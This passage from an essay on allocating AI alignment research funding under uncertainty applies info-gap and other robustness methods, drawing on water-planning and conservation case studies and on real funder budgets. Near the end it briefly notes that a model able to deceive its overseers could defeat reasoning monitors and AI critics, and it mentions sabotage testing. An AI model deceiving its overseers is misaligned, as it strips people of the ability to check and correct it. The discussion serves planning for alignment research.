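The foundation's agendas show how much this can matter. The table covers values of p from 0.3 to 0.9, and the average and standard deviation weight them equally. An agenda's regret is the gap between its expected value and the highest expected value of any agenda at the same p.

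| Measure | Oversight | Interpretability | Theory | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected value | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | Oversight |
| Lowest expected value | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 | Interpretability |
| Largest regret | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | Oversight |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Interpretability |

The second and third measures both use the worst case, but they rank different agendas first. Interpretability has the highest minimum, but at p = 0.9 it falls 4.2 points short of oversight. Standard deviation is a poor measure on its own because it reflects only how steady an agenda's results are, so an agenda that never removed any risk would get a perfect score of zero.

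How analysts measure errors can also determine which option looks most robust. In 2007 McCarthy and Lindenmayer used info-gap theory to assess forest catchments that provide both timber and city water. In 2012 Chisholm and Wintle considered a related choice, between conserving native vegetation and planting trees for timber, when future carbon and water prices were uncertain. Technion reports that if both prices were equally uncertain in relative terms, conservation was more robust for high requirements and the plantation for low ones, but that conservation became the more robust investment if the carbon price could be much more uncertain than the water price. Chisholm and Wintle recommend that analysts either use what they know about each uncertainty or justify treating them all alike.

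Rankings do not always depend on such choices. Arnold and colleagues (2014) studied the Kuiseb River in Namibia, where people and plants compete for water from irregular floods. More uncertainty about floods made every strategy perform worse but hardly changed how the strategies ranked on water supply or the survival of plant species. The best strategy for both was to control the most competitive plant, which left more groundwater for people and other species. A funder who finds an agenda that ranks first this consistently can spend less time choosing a measure.

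### Plans that change course

All the Sussex plans fixed in advance what to build and when. An adaptive plan instead specifies what to do now, what to watch and which observations would justify a change. Korteling and colleagues suggest that a company could monitor its system for signs of worsening conditions and keep its more substantial options ready. Ofwat, the economic regulator for England and Wales, asked companies for adaptive plans in its 2024 price review. Each company had to set out a core pathway of investments that made sense across a wide range of futures, along with alternative pathways and the points at which it would decide whether to switch.

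Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested the value of adapting on a standard hypothetical problem. A town benefits from releasing pollution into a lake, but too much will change the lake permanently. The town can fix a schedule of releases in advance, follow a rule that resets the amount every ten years, or follow one that resets it every year. The adaptive versions were more robust, but they did not remove the "price of robustness", the performance a planner gives up in a particular future to do acceptably in many. In the foundation's example, choosing interpretability over oversight gives up 2.6 points if p really is 0.7.

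The option to revise a plan can also become an excuse for delay. UK water companies must produce a new plan every five years, and Roach and colleagues say that the companies typically postpone large investments while they carry out cheap measures with little impact. Southern Water's actual plan for Sussex North included many of the same projects as the plans produced with info-gap and robust optimisation. By 2015 the company had built the River Arun scheme, and it had scheduled the pipeline for 2018, underground storage for 2020 and water reuse for 2026. The plans from both methods added more water earlier, perhaps partly because the researchers planned for 50 years, twice as long as a typical company plan.

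*The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025) points out that robust and flexible plans normally require people to foresee all possible scenarios and later interventions at the start. It describes a planning contest that addresses this difficulty. Contestants must develop a master plan for a national water grid under deep uncertainty, so researchers can compare their methods on a common problem.

These comparisons are still made within models, so the Cornish and Sussex studies do not show whether a company that follows their advice has fewer shortages than one that uses headroom. Even a good outcome would be weak evidence, because a company that built too little might still get enough rain to avoid shortages. To judge a method by its results, researchers would need to follow many plans over decades.

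### What a research funder can borrow

The most useful lesson from Cornwall is to keep testing an option after it has passed a test. A foundation should also test combinations of agendas, since two that fail separately may succeed together. It should use more than one measure of robustness and report which option does best on each.

Alignment funders cannot rely on simulators the way water planners do. A water company can run its model on past weather and check whether the simulated reservoir rises and falls as the real one did. Hall, Mortazavi-Naeini and colleagues propose using such models to estimate the frequency, duration and severity of water shortages, and found this feasible when they tried it on the Thames basin. An alignment funder could build an equally elaborate model of takeoff but could not check the payoffs against past results. Simulating more futures would make the calculation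 look more thorough without making the payoffs more reliable.

Water planners can also measure failure in days and megalitres, which lets them put a price on avoiding it. *Risk, robustness and water resources planning under uncertainty* measures risk in London as the expected yearly cost of restrictions on water use, so that people can compare the cost of more robustness with its benefit. The foundation can calculate how much expected value it gives up for robustness, but its figures for expected value and robustness both come from the same unverified table.

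The requirement is also easier to defend in water planning. South West Water had promised its customers a level of service, and Roach and colleagues could use 50 years of acceptable performance as their standard. No one has made the public a similar promise that alignment research will remove 4.2 points of risk, and society has no record of living safely with AI far more capable than people. Even a requirement based on what a rival programme would achieve depends on an estimate.

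Better methods may be hard to introduce even where the data are good. *Challenges for implementing water resources planning frameworks based on stochastic modelling assessments* (2014) compared four modelling trials with existing practice in England and Wales and identified practical, conceptual and institutional obstacles. A foundation with a small staff should therefore start with a table that its board can check by hand, and build a larger model only if it has data to test that model.

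## Learn from conservation

Conservation managers work with much less data than water companies. A species may have only a few dozen survivors, nobody can replay its decline on a simulator, and experts often estimate the probabilities from judgement alone. The foundation's position is closer to theirs than to a water company's. Ecologists have also often tried info-gap theory, and Hayes and colleagues had counted more than 20 such studies by 2013.

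### Three ways to save a rhino

The best-known example concerns the Sumatran rhino. In 1987 Maguire, Seal and Brussard used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it, and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. In *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (2005), Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the decision with info-gap theory. They considered three actions: moving animals to other sites (translocation), creating a new reserve, and captive breeding.

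The best action depends on what is killing off the population. The table gives the probability of each cause and, for each action, the chance that the population would survive 30 years. "Demographic accidents" are runs of bad luck in a tiny population, such as several male calves in a row.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
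| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

Each utility is a chance of survival, so the expected utility is the overall chance of survival. Captive breeding has the highest, at 19.5%, mainly because it protects animals well from poachers. It offers only a 1% chance of survival against the most likely cause.

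Regan and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, partly from their reading of the literature, and present them as an illustration. They also treat the four causes as mutually exclusive, although they think all four probably affect the rhino at once.

Their info-gap analysis uses expected utility as its process model, as the foundation's own analysis does. Neither would help someone who rejects expected utility altogether, because a requirement on the average can't rule out an action that nearly always fails under the most likely cause. Someone applying maximin to the four causes would choose the reserve, whose worst result is 9%.

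### Recomputing the crossing

Regan and colleagues report that the reserve overtakes captive breeding once the error reaches about 0.15, meaning that every number in the table may be off by 15%. Beyond 0.4, they report, captive breeding comes last. A recomputation from their printed table and equations gives different figures:

1. At horizon h, every utility can fall to (1 − h) times its estimate. This multiplies each action's expected utility by (1 − h).
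2. Every probability can rise or fall by a fraction h, but the four must still add up to 1. All three actions do worst against demographic accidents, so the worst case raises that probability to 0.5(1 + h) and lowers the other three by a fraction h.
3. For captive breeding, the other three causes contribute 0.19 to the expected utility and demographic accidents contribute 0.005. The worst average is 0.19(1 − h) + 0.005(1 + h), or 0.195 − 0.185h.
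4. For the reserve, the same step gives 0.095(1 − h) + 0.045(1 + h), or 0.14 − 0.05h.
5. The worst cases are therefore (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h) for captive breeding and (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h) for the reserve. They are equal when 0.055 = 0.135h, so h is about 0.41.

At an error of 0.15, captive breeding still guarantees 0.142, while the reserve guarantees only 0.113. Captive breeding falls behind translocation at 0.71, not 0.4. The next table gives the recomputed robustness of each action.

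| Requirement | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

In both the paper and the recomputation, captive breeding is the more robust choice at a requirement of 0.12. At 0.07, the reserve is more robust in the paper, with a robustness of about 0.34, but the two actions practically tie in the recomputation. The printed equations do not explain the difference, which could come from a misprint in the table or an assumption that the equations leave out.

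The reversal still occurs, but it takes a much larger error than the paper states. An error of 0.15 would raise the probability of demographic accidents from 0.5 to 0.575, and any two experts might differ by that much. An error of 0.41 would raise it to 0.70. A manager who read the published curves would think a small error could overturn the case for captive breeding, but according to the table, the case is fairly robust.

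Step 5 also shows that the factor (1 − h) cancels, so errors in the utilities don't affect where the curves cross. The crossing is an ordinary break-even probability. If the other three causes keep their proportions, captive breeding has the higher expected utility unless the chance of demographic accidents exceeds 0.70, and a manager could have found that figure without info-gap theory.

Allowing for errors in the utilities can change which action is more robust. If only the probabilities were uncertain, the curves would cross at a requirement of 0.12 instead of 0.071. For a manager who needed a 10% chance of survival, the reserve would then be more robust, but captive breeding is more robust when the utilities are uncertain too. Interpretability lost its lead over oversight in the same way when the foundation let its payoffs vary.

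### What became of the rhinos

Captive breeding went badly at first. Regan and colleagues, citing a 1995 article by Alan Rabinowitz, write that it failed to increase the population and that capturing wild animals seriously harmed at least some of the groups they came from. They list five possible explanations:

- The analysis left out a relevant cause of decline.
- The causes overlapped.
- The causes changed over time.
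- The probabilities or utilities were wrong.
- The numbers were right, but the actual cause was one against which captive breeding does poorly.

Their info-gap analysis deals only with wrong numbers. The last explanation is plain bad luck, which no decision rule can prevent.

In the mid-1980s, small groups of Sumatran rhinos survived in Malaysia, Thailand, Burma and Indonesia. The species now lives only in Indonesia, according to *Dos rinocerontes de Sumatra embarazadas dan esperanza para salvar la especie* (Teletica, 2026). *Pregnancies of two Sumatran rhinos raise hope for conservation efforts* (Sufa, 2026) puts the wild population at fewer than 80, while *Two Sumatran rhinos at an Indonesian sanctuary are pregnant* (Villellas, 2026) puts it at fewer than 50. *Indonesia to capture last-known wild Bornean rhino for IVF* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that only two rhinos of the Bornean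 subspecies are known to exist, both female, and that one already lives in a sanctuary.

Some of the better news now comes from captive rhinos. Two females at the Way Kambas sanctuary in Sumatra, Ratu and Delilah, are pregnant and due in May 2027, and Villellas notes that one of them was born there. Indonesia's plan for the Bornean rhino also depends on capturing animals and then using in-vitro fertilisation.

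Someone judging the 1987 recommendation in 1995 would have called it a mistake, but by 2026 they might say that captive breeding started badly and later became one of the species' main hopes. The species as a whole has survived for 30 years, which counts as success by the table's measure, although it has disappeared from several countries. How the recommendation is judged depends on the date and the measure, and nobody can observe what a new reserve would have achieved instead.

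Even a clear failure would be weak evidence about the rule that chose the action. By the printed estimates, captive breeding had an 80.5% chance of failing, and both alternatives were more likely to fail. Suppose a critic gives equal probability to two views: that the estimated 19.5% chance of survival was right, and that the true chance was only 7.1%, the worst case where the curves cross. If the population then died out, the critic should raise the probability of the pessimistic view from 50% to about 54%, because extinction was likely on either view.

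The early failure is also weak evidence for info-gap theory in particular, because Regan and colleagues already knew about the failure when they chose their numbers. Their info-gap analysis recommends captive breeding too when the requirement is 0.12.

### Choosing reserves

Moilanen, Runge and colleagues (2006), in *Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis*, work through an invented example with 15 possible sites for a nature reserve, a budget for three of them, and three species to protect. Each site has an estimated probability, with a standard error, that each species lives there. They add up each species' probabilities over the chosen sites and score the network by the lowest of the three totals.

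If the estimates are exactly right, the best choice is sites 2, 10 and 12, with a score of 1.3. If each estimate could be too high by half its standard error, the best choice is sites 1, 11 and 12, which would still score at least 1.05. Two of the three sites change because allowing for error lowers the value of sites with high but uncertain estimates.

Moilanen and colleagues also point out a weakness in the usual method, which finds the cheapest network of sites that meets a target for every species. Planners cannot remove any site from such a network without missing a target, so at least one species will usually barely meet its target. A small error in that species' data is then enough to make the plan fail. A funder who trims every grant to the least that seems sufficient would run the same risk.

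In another of their calculations, three sites have a 90%, 95% and 85% chance of holding a species. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of them holds it is 99.9%. Lowering each estimate by one standard error, to 80%, 75% and 75%, still leaves a chance of 98.75%. But if the sites are close together and their populations rise and fall in step, the chance drops to 80%, because the three sites are then no better than one. For N sites whose populations have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent sites is N / [(N − 1)ρ + 1]. With three sites and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5.

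Three alignment projects that rely on the same assumption could fail together. Grants to three oversight teams would give the foundation little extra protection against a sudden takeoff, however good each team was.

### When to stop looking for a pest

A manager who has tried to eradicate an invasive species must decide how many surveys without a sighting to require before declaring success. Stopping too soon lets the pest recover, but unnecessary surveys waste money. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), in *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, set a limit on the total expected cost and looked for the number of surveys that could tolerate the largest error in the estimated probability that the pest was still present without exceeding that limit. They concluded that a manager who wants robustness should conduct at least the number of surveys that minimises the expected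 cost.

Sniedovich replied that their model breaks the nesting axiom, and he gave a counterexample to the conclusion for another version of the model in the paper's appendix. He also argued that anyone could solve the problem by inspection, and that the real difficulty was defining robustness.

An invented example supports him on the last point. Suppose each survey after the first costs 1 unit, falsely declaring success costs 100, and the manager will accept an expected cost of up to 20. The estimated chance that the pest survives is 70% after one empty survey, and each further empty survey multiplies it by 0.7. After ten surveys the manager has spent 9 units, so declaring success is acceptable if the chance of survival is at most 11%, and the estimate is 2.8%. After 18 surveys the limit is 3% and the estimate is 0.16%.

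| Measure of robustness | Best number of surveys |
|---|---|
| How many times larger the limit is than the estimate | 18 |
| The difference between the limit and the estimate | 10 |
| The limit alone, ignoring a poor estimate | 1 |

Rout and colleagues used a proportional measure, like the one in the top row. The plain difference gives the same answer as minimising expected cost. Sniedovich suggests that the limit alone may be appropriate when the estimates are little better than rumours. But declaring success after one survey would be rash here, because it ignores that each empty survey makes the pest's survival less likely. A manager can believe this without trusting the exact estimates.

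### Dividing money between defences

In *Choosing ecosystem service investments that are robust to uncertainty across multiple parameters*, Chisholm and Wintle (2012) ranked native vegetation and timber, and the ranking depended on how they modelled uncertain prices. They started from a model they call "no-information", which made the carbon and water prices equally uncertain in relative terms.

Assuming equal errors can decide a ranking, even though it sounds neutral. The foundation also assumed this when it let every payoff fall by the same fraction. If p is exactly 0.7 and the requirement is 4.2, theory has a robustness of 0.125 and interpretability 0.106. If theory's payoffs could be off by twice as large a fraction as interpretability's, theory's robustness halves to 0.06 and it drops to third. The foundation has reason to think that theory is harder to judge, and assuming equal errors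 would ignore that.

The closest conservation case to a research portfolio comes from Barrow Island, a nature reserve and industrial site off Western Australia. The Asian house gecko, which travels well in cargo, has driven several other gecko species extinct elsewhere. It reached the island in 2015, and managers eradicated it. *Cost-effective management of invasive species* (Liu, 2022) examines how to divide a budget among quarantine to keep geckos out, surveillance to find new arrivals, and eradication.

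*Cost-effective portfolio allocation across quarantine, surveillance and eradication using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quarantine was the most efficient of the three, but that quarantine and surveillance together were more robust to errors in the ecological model. It concluded that quarantine should still get more money than surveillance.

A mixture of defences can do slightly worse than a single defence if our estimates are right, but better if they are too optimistic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that spending the whole budget on quarantine would stop 95% of invasions. Splitting it between quarantine and surveillance would pay for quarantine that stops 90% and surveillance that catches 45% of the rest, so 5.5% of invasions would succeed instead of 5%. If the 95%, 90% and 45% are each really a tenth lower, 14.5% of invasions get past quarantine alone,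 but only 11.3% get past both defences, because surveillance catches some of what quarantine misses.

The advantage comes from putting one defence behind another. The foundation's table cannot represent this because it adds payoffs together, yet DeepMind's plan is structured this way, with monitoring behind training.

In *Protecting islands from pest invasion*, Moore, Rout and colleagues modelled an invasion of the same island by black rats and found that the lowest-cost plan seldom combined quarantine with surveillance. Their recommendation also differed from what the island's managers were doing. They suggest this is because managers tend to avoid risk and because it is hard to put management, environmental and social costs on one scale. The contrast with the gecko results fits the idea that caution favours a mixture, but the two studies used different pests and models, so caution may not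 explain all of the difference.

Liu's results also depended on the model of how geckos spread, and the thesis leaves out environmental damage and the wider costs of an invasion. Including them could change how much surveillance is worth paying for.

Adams and Pressey (2011), in *An info-gap model to examine the robustness of cost-efficient budget allocations*, studied a funder who chooses conservation projects by the ratio of benefit to cost. Errors in the two estimates compound, so if a project's benefit turns out 20% lower than estimated and its cost 20% higher, the ratio is a third lower. Adams and Pressey therefore asked how wrong the estimates could be before the portfolio contained more misallocations than the funder would accept. This method could suit a foundation that receives many small applications and can tolerate funding a few of the wrong ones, but not many. They tried it only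 on hypothetical data.

Spreading money also has a drawback. *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (McCarthy, 2014) describes a study by McCarthy and Hugh Possingham that compared two ways of restoring vegetation. Using both at once to learn which worked better was rarely the best plan, even if monitoring cost nothing, because some of the money always went to the inferior method. But critics of conservation triage, which directs money wherever it will save most, want to keep every species alive a little longer in case a breakthrough or new funding arrives. McCarthy replies that triage is simply rational allocation, but he grants that nobody knows how to include future breakthroughs in the calculation.

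### Do these decisions turn out better?

McCarthy also applies several rules to one problem. A manager must decide how long to search a site for an invasive plant. In one version, there is a 40% chance that the plant is there, and the chance of missing it after x hours is e^(−2x). Removing it takes 3 hours of work if the search finds it and 10 hours if it escapes. His formulas then give these search times:

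| Rule | Hours of searching |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 0.86 |
| Maximin | 1.32 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 |
| Best chance of spending no more than 4 hours in total | 1 |
| Best chance of spending no more than 6 hours in total | 3 |

The two bottom rows follow from the rule of searching until just enough time remains to remove the plant if it turns up. The rule doesn't depend on the chance that the plant is present or on how easily searchers find it, so disputes about those numbers don't affect it. But it depends entirely on the limit, and McCarthy doubts that many managers are equally content with any cost below a limit and equally unhappy with any cost above it.

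McCarthy found that the info-gap answer to a similar search problem changed with the initial estimates, the maximum cost allowed and the way the sets around the estimates widened. He had published several info-gap papers, including the eradication study and one on forest catchments, but by 2014 he agreed with critics that the theory overstates how much uncertainty it can handle. He argues that an estimate and a rule for widening the sets around it are about as hard to specify as a probability distribution, so a manager who can't justify a distribution can't easily justify an info-gap model either. Like Burgman, he still considers info-gap theory useful for testing a decision against errors in a reasonable best guess.

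Info-gap analysis sometimes changes the recommendation that wildlife managers get. *Integrating info-gap decision theory with robust population management* (Post van der Burg and Tyre, 2011) applied it to the Mountain Plover, an endangered bird. A standard sensitivity analysis suggested that protecting nests would have little effect on population growth. The info-gap analysis instead favoured marking as many nests as possible to keep the population stable, because the survival of young and adult birds was so uncertain. The study could not show which advice would leave more plovers alive.

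Nobody seems to have checked whether the models behind these methods are accurate enough. McCarthy writes that this "has not yet been examined", and he calls for evidence on how well the methods cope with uncertainty in practice. The later work on Barrow Island also compares budgets inside a model.

A field test would have to be large. If one rule led to success in 50% of decisions and another in 60%, which would be a valuable improvement, researchers would need to follow about 385 decisions under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Conservation agencies might manage that for pest surveys or small reserves, which are numerous and show results within years. A test that size would not be possible for decisions about the Sumatran rhino or, in alignment funding, about takeoff.

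## Build an alignment portfolio

Nobody appears to have published an info-gap analysis of an AI safety budget, but funders publish what they spend, and some explain what they expect from AI.

### How funders and a lab choose now

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships with the team.

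Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but most of its work would be worth doing even if it took much longer. One team plans only for an early arrival, while the other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across arrival dates. The post gives no probabilities and doesn't discuss how sudden a takeoff might be.

A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes three kinds of grant: proposals from applicants, renewals, and new organisations that staff design to fill a gap. In the comments, someone from Coefficient Giving says the funder turns down some useful work because its expected return is below the bar for the next grant. This is close to the expected-value rule with diminishing returns. Staff time also limits grantmaking. According to the post, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars go unspent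 for another year.

The UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, or about £450,000 each. The UK government justified the scheme partly by arguing that distrust holds back AI adoption, so solving alignment would help Britain compete. By that argument, the research would benefit Britain even if catastrophe were unlikely. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the company's contribution differently, as a way to support approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading labs. In February 2026 the UK government was planning a second round, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

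AI companies publish less about money. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained the company's research in terms of three scenarios for how hard alignment would be:

| Scenario | Assumption | Anthropic's intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce near-term harms |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe training methods |
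| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm |

Anthropic called this a "portfolio approach", but aimed it mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought research was most likely to make a large difference. The pessimistic row also includes a benefit missing from the foundation's table. If good alignment methods fail and good tests reveal the failure, the evidence might persuade governments to stop. Anthropic also admitted to a conflict between the scenarios. It wanted to study the most capable models, but doing so could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, which would do the most harm in the pessimistic scenario.

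Anthropic's staff still expect the hardest part to come later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. His colleague Jan Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

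Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of October 2026, is organised around target dates instead of the three scenarios and gives no budget. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It has retired its alignment goal while reconsidering which goals would be most effective. One part of that goal, an extra check on training data, had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

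### Rank divisions of the budget

None of these organisations has to choose a single agenda, and neither does the foundation if it can split its money. It should therefore rank whole divisions of the budget. With constant returns, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Division | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff | Expected value at p = 0.7 | Expected value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oversight | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | None |
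| 62.5% oversight, 37.5% theory | 7.4 | 4 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Half oversight, half theory | 6.5 | 5 | 6.05 | 1.25 |
| 40% oversight, 60% theory | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| All interpretability | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

Splitting the budget equally between oversight and theory beats interpretability for every value of p, but the foundation can match interpretability's 4 points after a sudden takeoff with less theory. The split in the second row does this and gives up 0.9 points of expected value, compared with 2.6 for the equal split.

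The last column shows how much expected value the board gives up for each extra point of protection against a sudden takeoff, which is about 0.31 points as money moves from oversight to theory. At 40% oversight and 60% theory, the result is the same in both scenarios, so the board no longer needs to agree on p. Expected value at the nominal estimate is then 1.5 points lower than with oversight alone, a drop of about a fifth. If the board requires only 5 points in each scenario, it can keep slightly more expected value. The best division that meets this requirement is an even split, with an expected value of 6.05.

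If the foundation can divide its money, none goes to interpretability under the cautious rules that favored it as a single agenda. Under both maximin and maxmin expected value with p between 0.3 and 0.9, 40% goes to oversight and the rest to theory. Under minimax regret, 47% goes to oversight. Interpretability was also the most robust single agenda under info-gap at r = 4.2, but a split of 60% oversight and 40% theory meets that requirement at every p and has an expected value of 6.3.

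All this depends on theory removing 9 points after a sudden takeoff. Some mixture of oversight and theory beats interpretability in both scenarios as long as theory removes more than 5.2 points in that case. If theory is not ready in time and removes only 2, an even split between oversight and theory removes only 1.5 after a sudden takeoff, and interpretability would protect the board better.

### What insurance costs when returns diminish

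The price is lower if each agenda's results grow with the square root of its funding, because the expected-value rule already spreads the money.

| Shares (oversight, interpretability, theory) | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff | Expected value at p = 0.7 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, 22%, 23% (best at p = 0.7) | 11.18 | 6.99 | 9.92 | None |
| 35%, 23%, 42% (best at p = 0.5) | 10.27 | 8.33 | 9.69 | 2.3% |
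| 20%, 23%, 57% (highest guarantee) | 9.15 | 9.15 | 9.15 | 8% |

The foundation gains the most protection from the first few percent of expected value it gives up. If it divides the budget as if p were 0.5, it gives up 2.3% of its expected value and gets over 60% of the extra protection it would get by giving up the full 8%. That is a good trade for a board whose best guess is 0.7 but that could not defend that guess against someone who said 0.5.

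Interpretability now stays in the portfolio. If the foundation dropped it and divided the money between oversight and theory, the highest result it could guarantee would fall from 9.15 points to 8.04. The first money spent on interpretability does more good than extra money spent on agendas that are already well funded.

### Who has a requirement?

A requirement makes most sense when missing it would change what the decision-maker does next. An AI company, for example, can delay a model that misses a safety requirement. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. The Anthropic roadmap argues that the company's tests and monitoring are enough to show that its current models are very unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage. If the company could not make that argument about its next model, it would have a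 reason to hold the model back.

A company's threshold, however, applies to the risk that remains, not the amount that research removes. Suppose that without the research, the chance of catastrophe would be 30% after a gradual takeoff and 50% after a sudden one, and that a company will accept at most 25% in either case, which is a very permissive limit. It needs to remove 5 percentage points of risk in the gradual scenario and 25 in the sudden one. No division of the research budget in the tables removes close to 25 points, so the company should delay deployment whichever division it chooses.

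A small funder has no comparable cut-off, because its own contribution is too small for any amount of risk reduction to count as good enough. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The total is about $1.8 billion, over half of it from Coefficient Giving, though the estimates are mostly best guesses and include some double counting. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026, expects to give $4 million, about 0.2% of the total. If all this money removed 10 points of risk, an average 0.2% of it would remove 0.02 points.

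Small funders should instead ask what their money adds to everyone else's. Suppose the field spends 80% on oversight, 15% on interpretability and 5% on theory, again with square-root returns, but with payoffs that now refer to the whole field's budget. At p = 0.7, adding 1% of the field's budget to oversight removes about 0.04 points of risk, compared with 0.06 for interpretability and 0.10 for theory. Theory remains the best use of a small grant at every p from 0 to 1, because so little money has gone there. A small funder can therefore put everything into one agenda, without settling the argument about takeoff, and still make the field more diverse.

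Real spending may be similarly lopsided. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, mostly in the companies' own training teams. Resolution argues that safety research in the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. But a gap can close quickly, and Resolution's own $160 million grant helps close this one. If theory's share rose to 15% and oversight's fell to 70%, theory and interpretability would be almost equally good uses of a small grant at p = 0.7, and the funder would need to think about p again.

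EA Funds is also planning around other funders' money. It is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will make fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. A small grant that helps a new team survive until that money arrives may be worth more than the research it directly funds.

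### The case for and against caution

Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 29% prevents as much expected harm as cutting it from 10% to 9%. The foundation therefore doesn't have the reason people usually have for being cautious with their own money, which is that each extra pound matters less to them than the one before.

The running example also has only two final outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe. Anyone who wants to avoid catastrophe and trusts p and the payoffs should choose the division that makes it least likely, however much they dislike risk, because there is no safer middle outcome to choose. Ordinary risk aversion therefore can't justify a half-and-half division, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 points. The justification has to be that the board doesn't trust p.

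Philanthropists also have reason to accept risk because a few large successes can make up for many failed grants. Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, and wants to "bet big from the start" when it is confident in a team. Accepting risk this way suits a field where nobody can tell in advance which approach will work.

The argument is weaker for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving. If a small foundation backs the wrong agenda, other funders can make up for it. Coefficient Giving supplies over half the money, so its mistakes largely become the field's. It warns would-be founders that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions and that avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure, so even a long run of grants might not reveal an error they all share.

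Some grants can also do harm. One commenter on the recruitment post calls Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A sensible funder can tolerate many failures that only waste money and still be strict about grants that might increase the risk, for example by speeding up dangerous AI.

### Agendas that fail together

Splitting money across research bets gives little protection if they all fail for the same reason. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, but in which any success would give people more reason for confidence before they train a superintelligent system. Suppose a funder has five such bets, each with a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Now suppose that all five rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each bet has a 40%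 chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false. Each bet still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 46%. Ten bets instead of five would raise it only to just under 50%.

Resolution has shared dependencies of this kind. It is investing heavily in AI that can help with all its bets, but is not confident this will work in time. At first, its only funder is Coefficient Giving. Resolution has good reasons to keep the research together, since a partial success in one area may fill a gap in another, and researchers who hit an obstacle can warn their colleagues. It plans to give its research directors a lot of independence and will spend a small part of its grant on outside research. Even so, a funder who wants protection should also pay for teams that would survive if Resolution's approach to automation failed.

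To find shared dependencies, a funder can sort agendas by their assumptions instead of their methods. Arb Research's descriptions of the agendas make this fairly easy. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the writing reflects how the model reaches its answers. Methods that use AI critics or AI-generated training data depend on those models giving honest judgements. A model that could deceive its overseers might defeat all of these. AI control doesn't rely on the models being honest, and some interpretability research looks for deception in a model's internal activity even when its behaviour looks safe. Either would diversify a portfolio of oversight grants more than another oversight team would.

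Agendas can also undermine each other. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares working for a global pause in AI development with preparing for a race that nobody stops. In a race, safety-minded companies would need a lead over their rivals to have time for alignment research just before building superintelligence. Alexander thinks the natural strategy is to work as hard as possible for the pause and keep the other plan ready. He objects to proposals that safety-minded companies stop on their own, because they would lose the lead that the backup plan needs for little or no increase in the chance of a pause. A funder who supports both plans should check that neither grant destroys the conditions the other needs.

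Agendas in a portfolio can share a weakness if they depend on the same source of money. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports a projection that wealth from AI companies will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares as planned. It says a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why the shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, there would be more time to do the research, but if investors had reacted to a serious accident, the need would be urgent. In either case, grants to several agendas could end in the same year.

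### Reserves and staged grants

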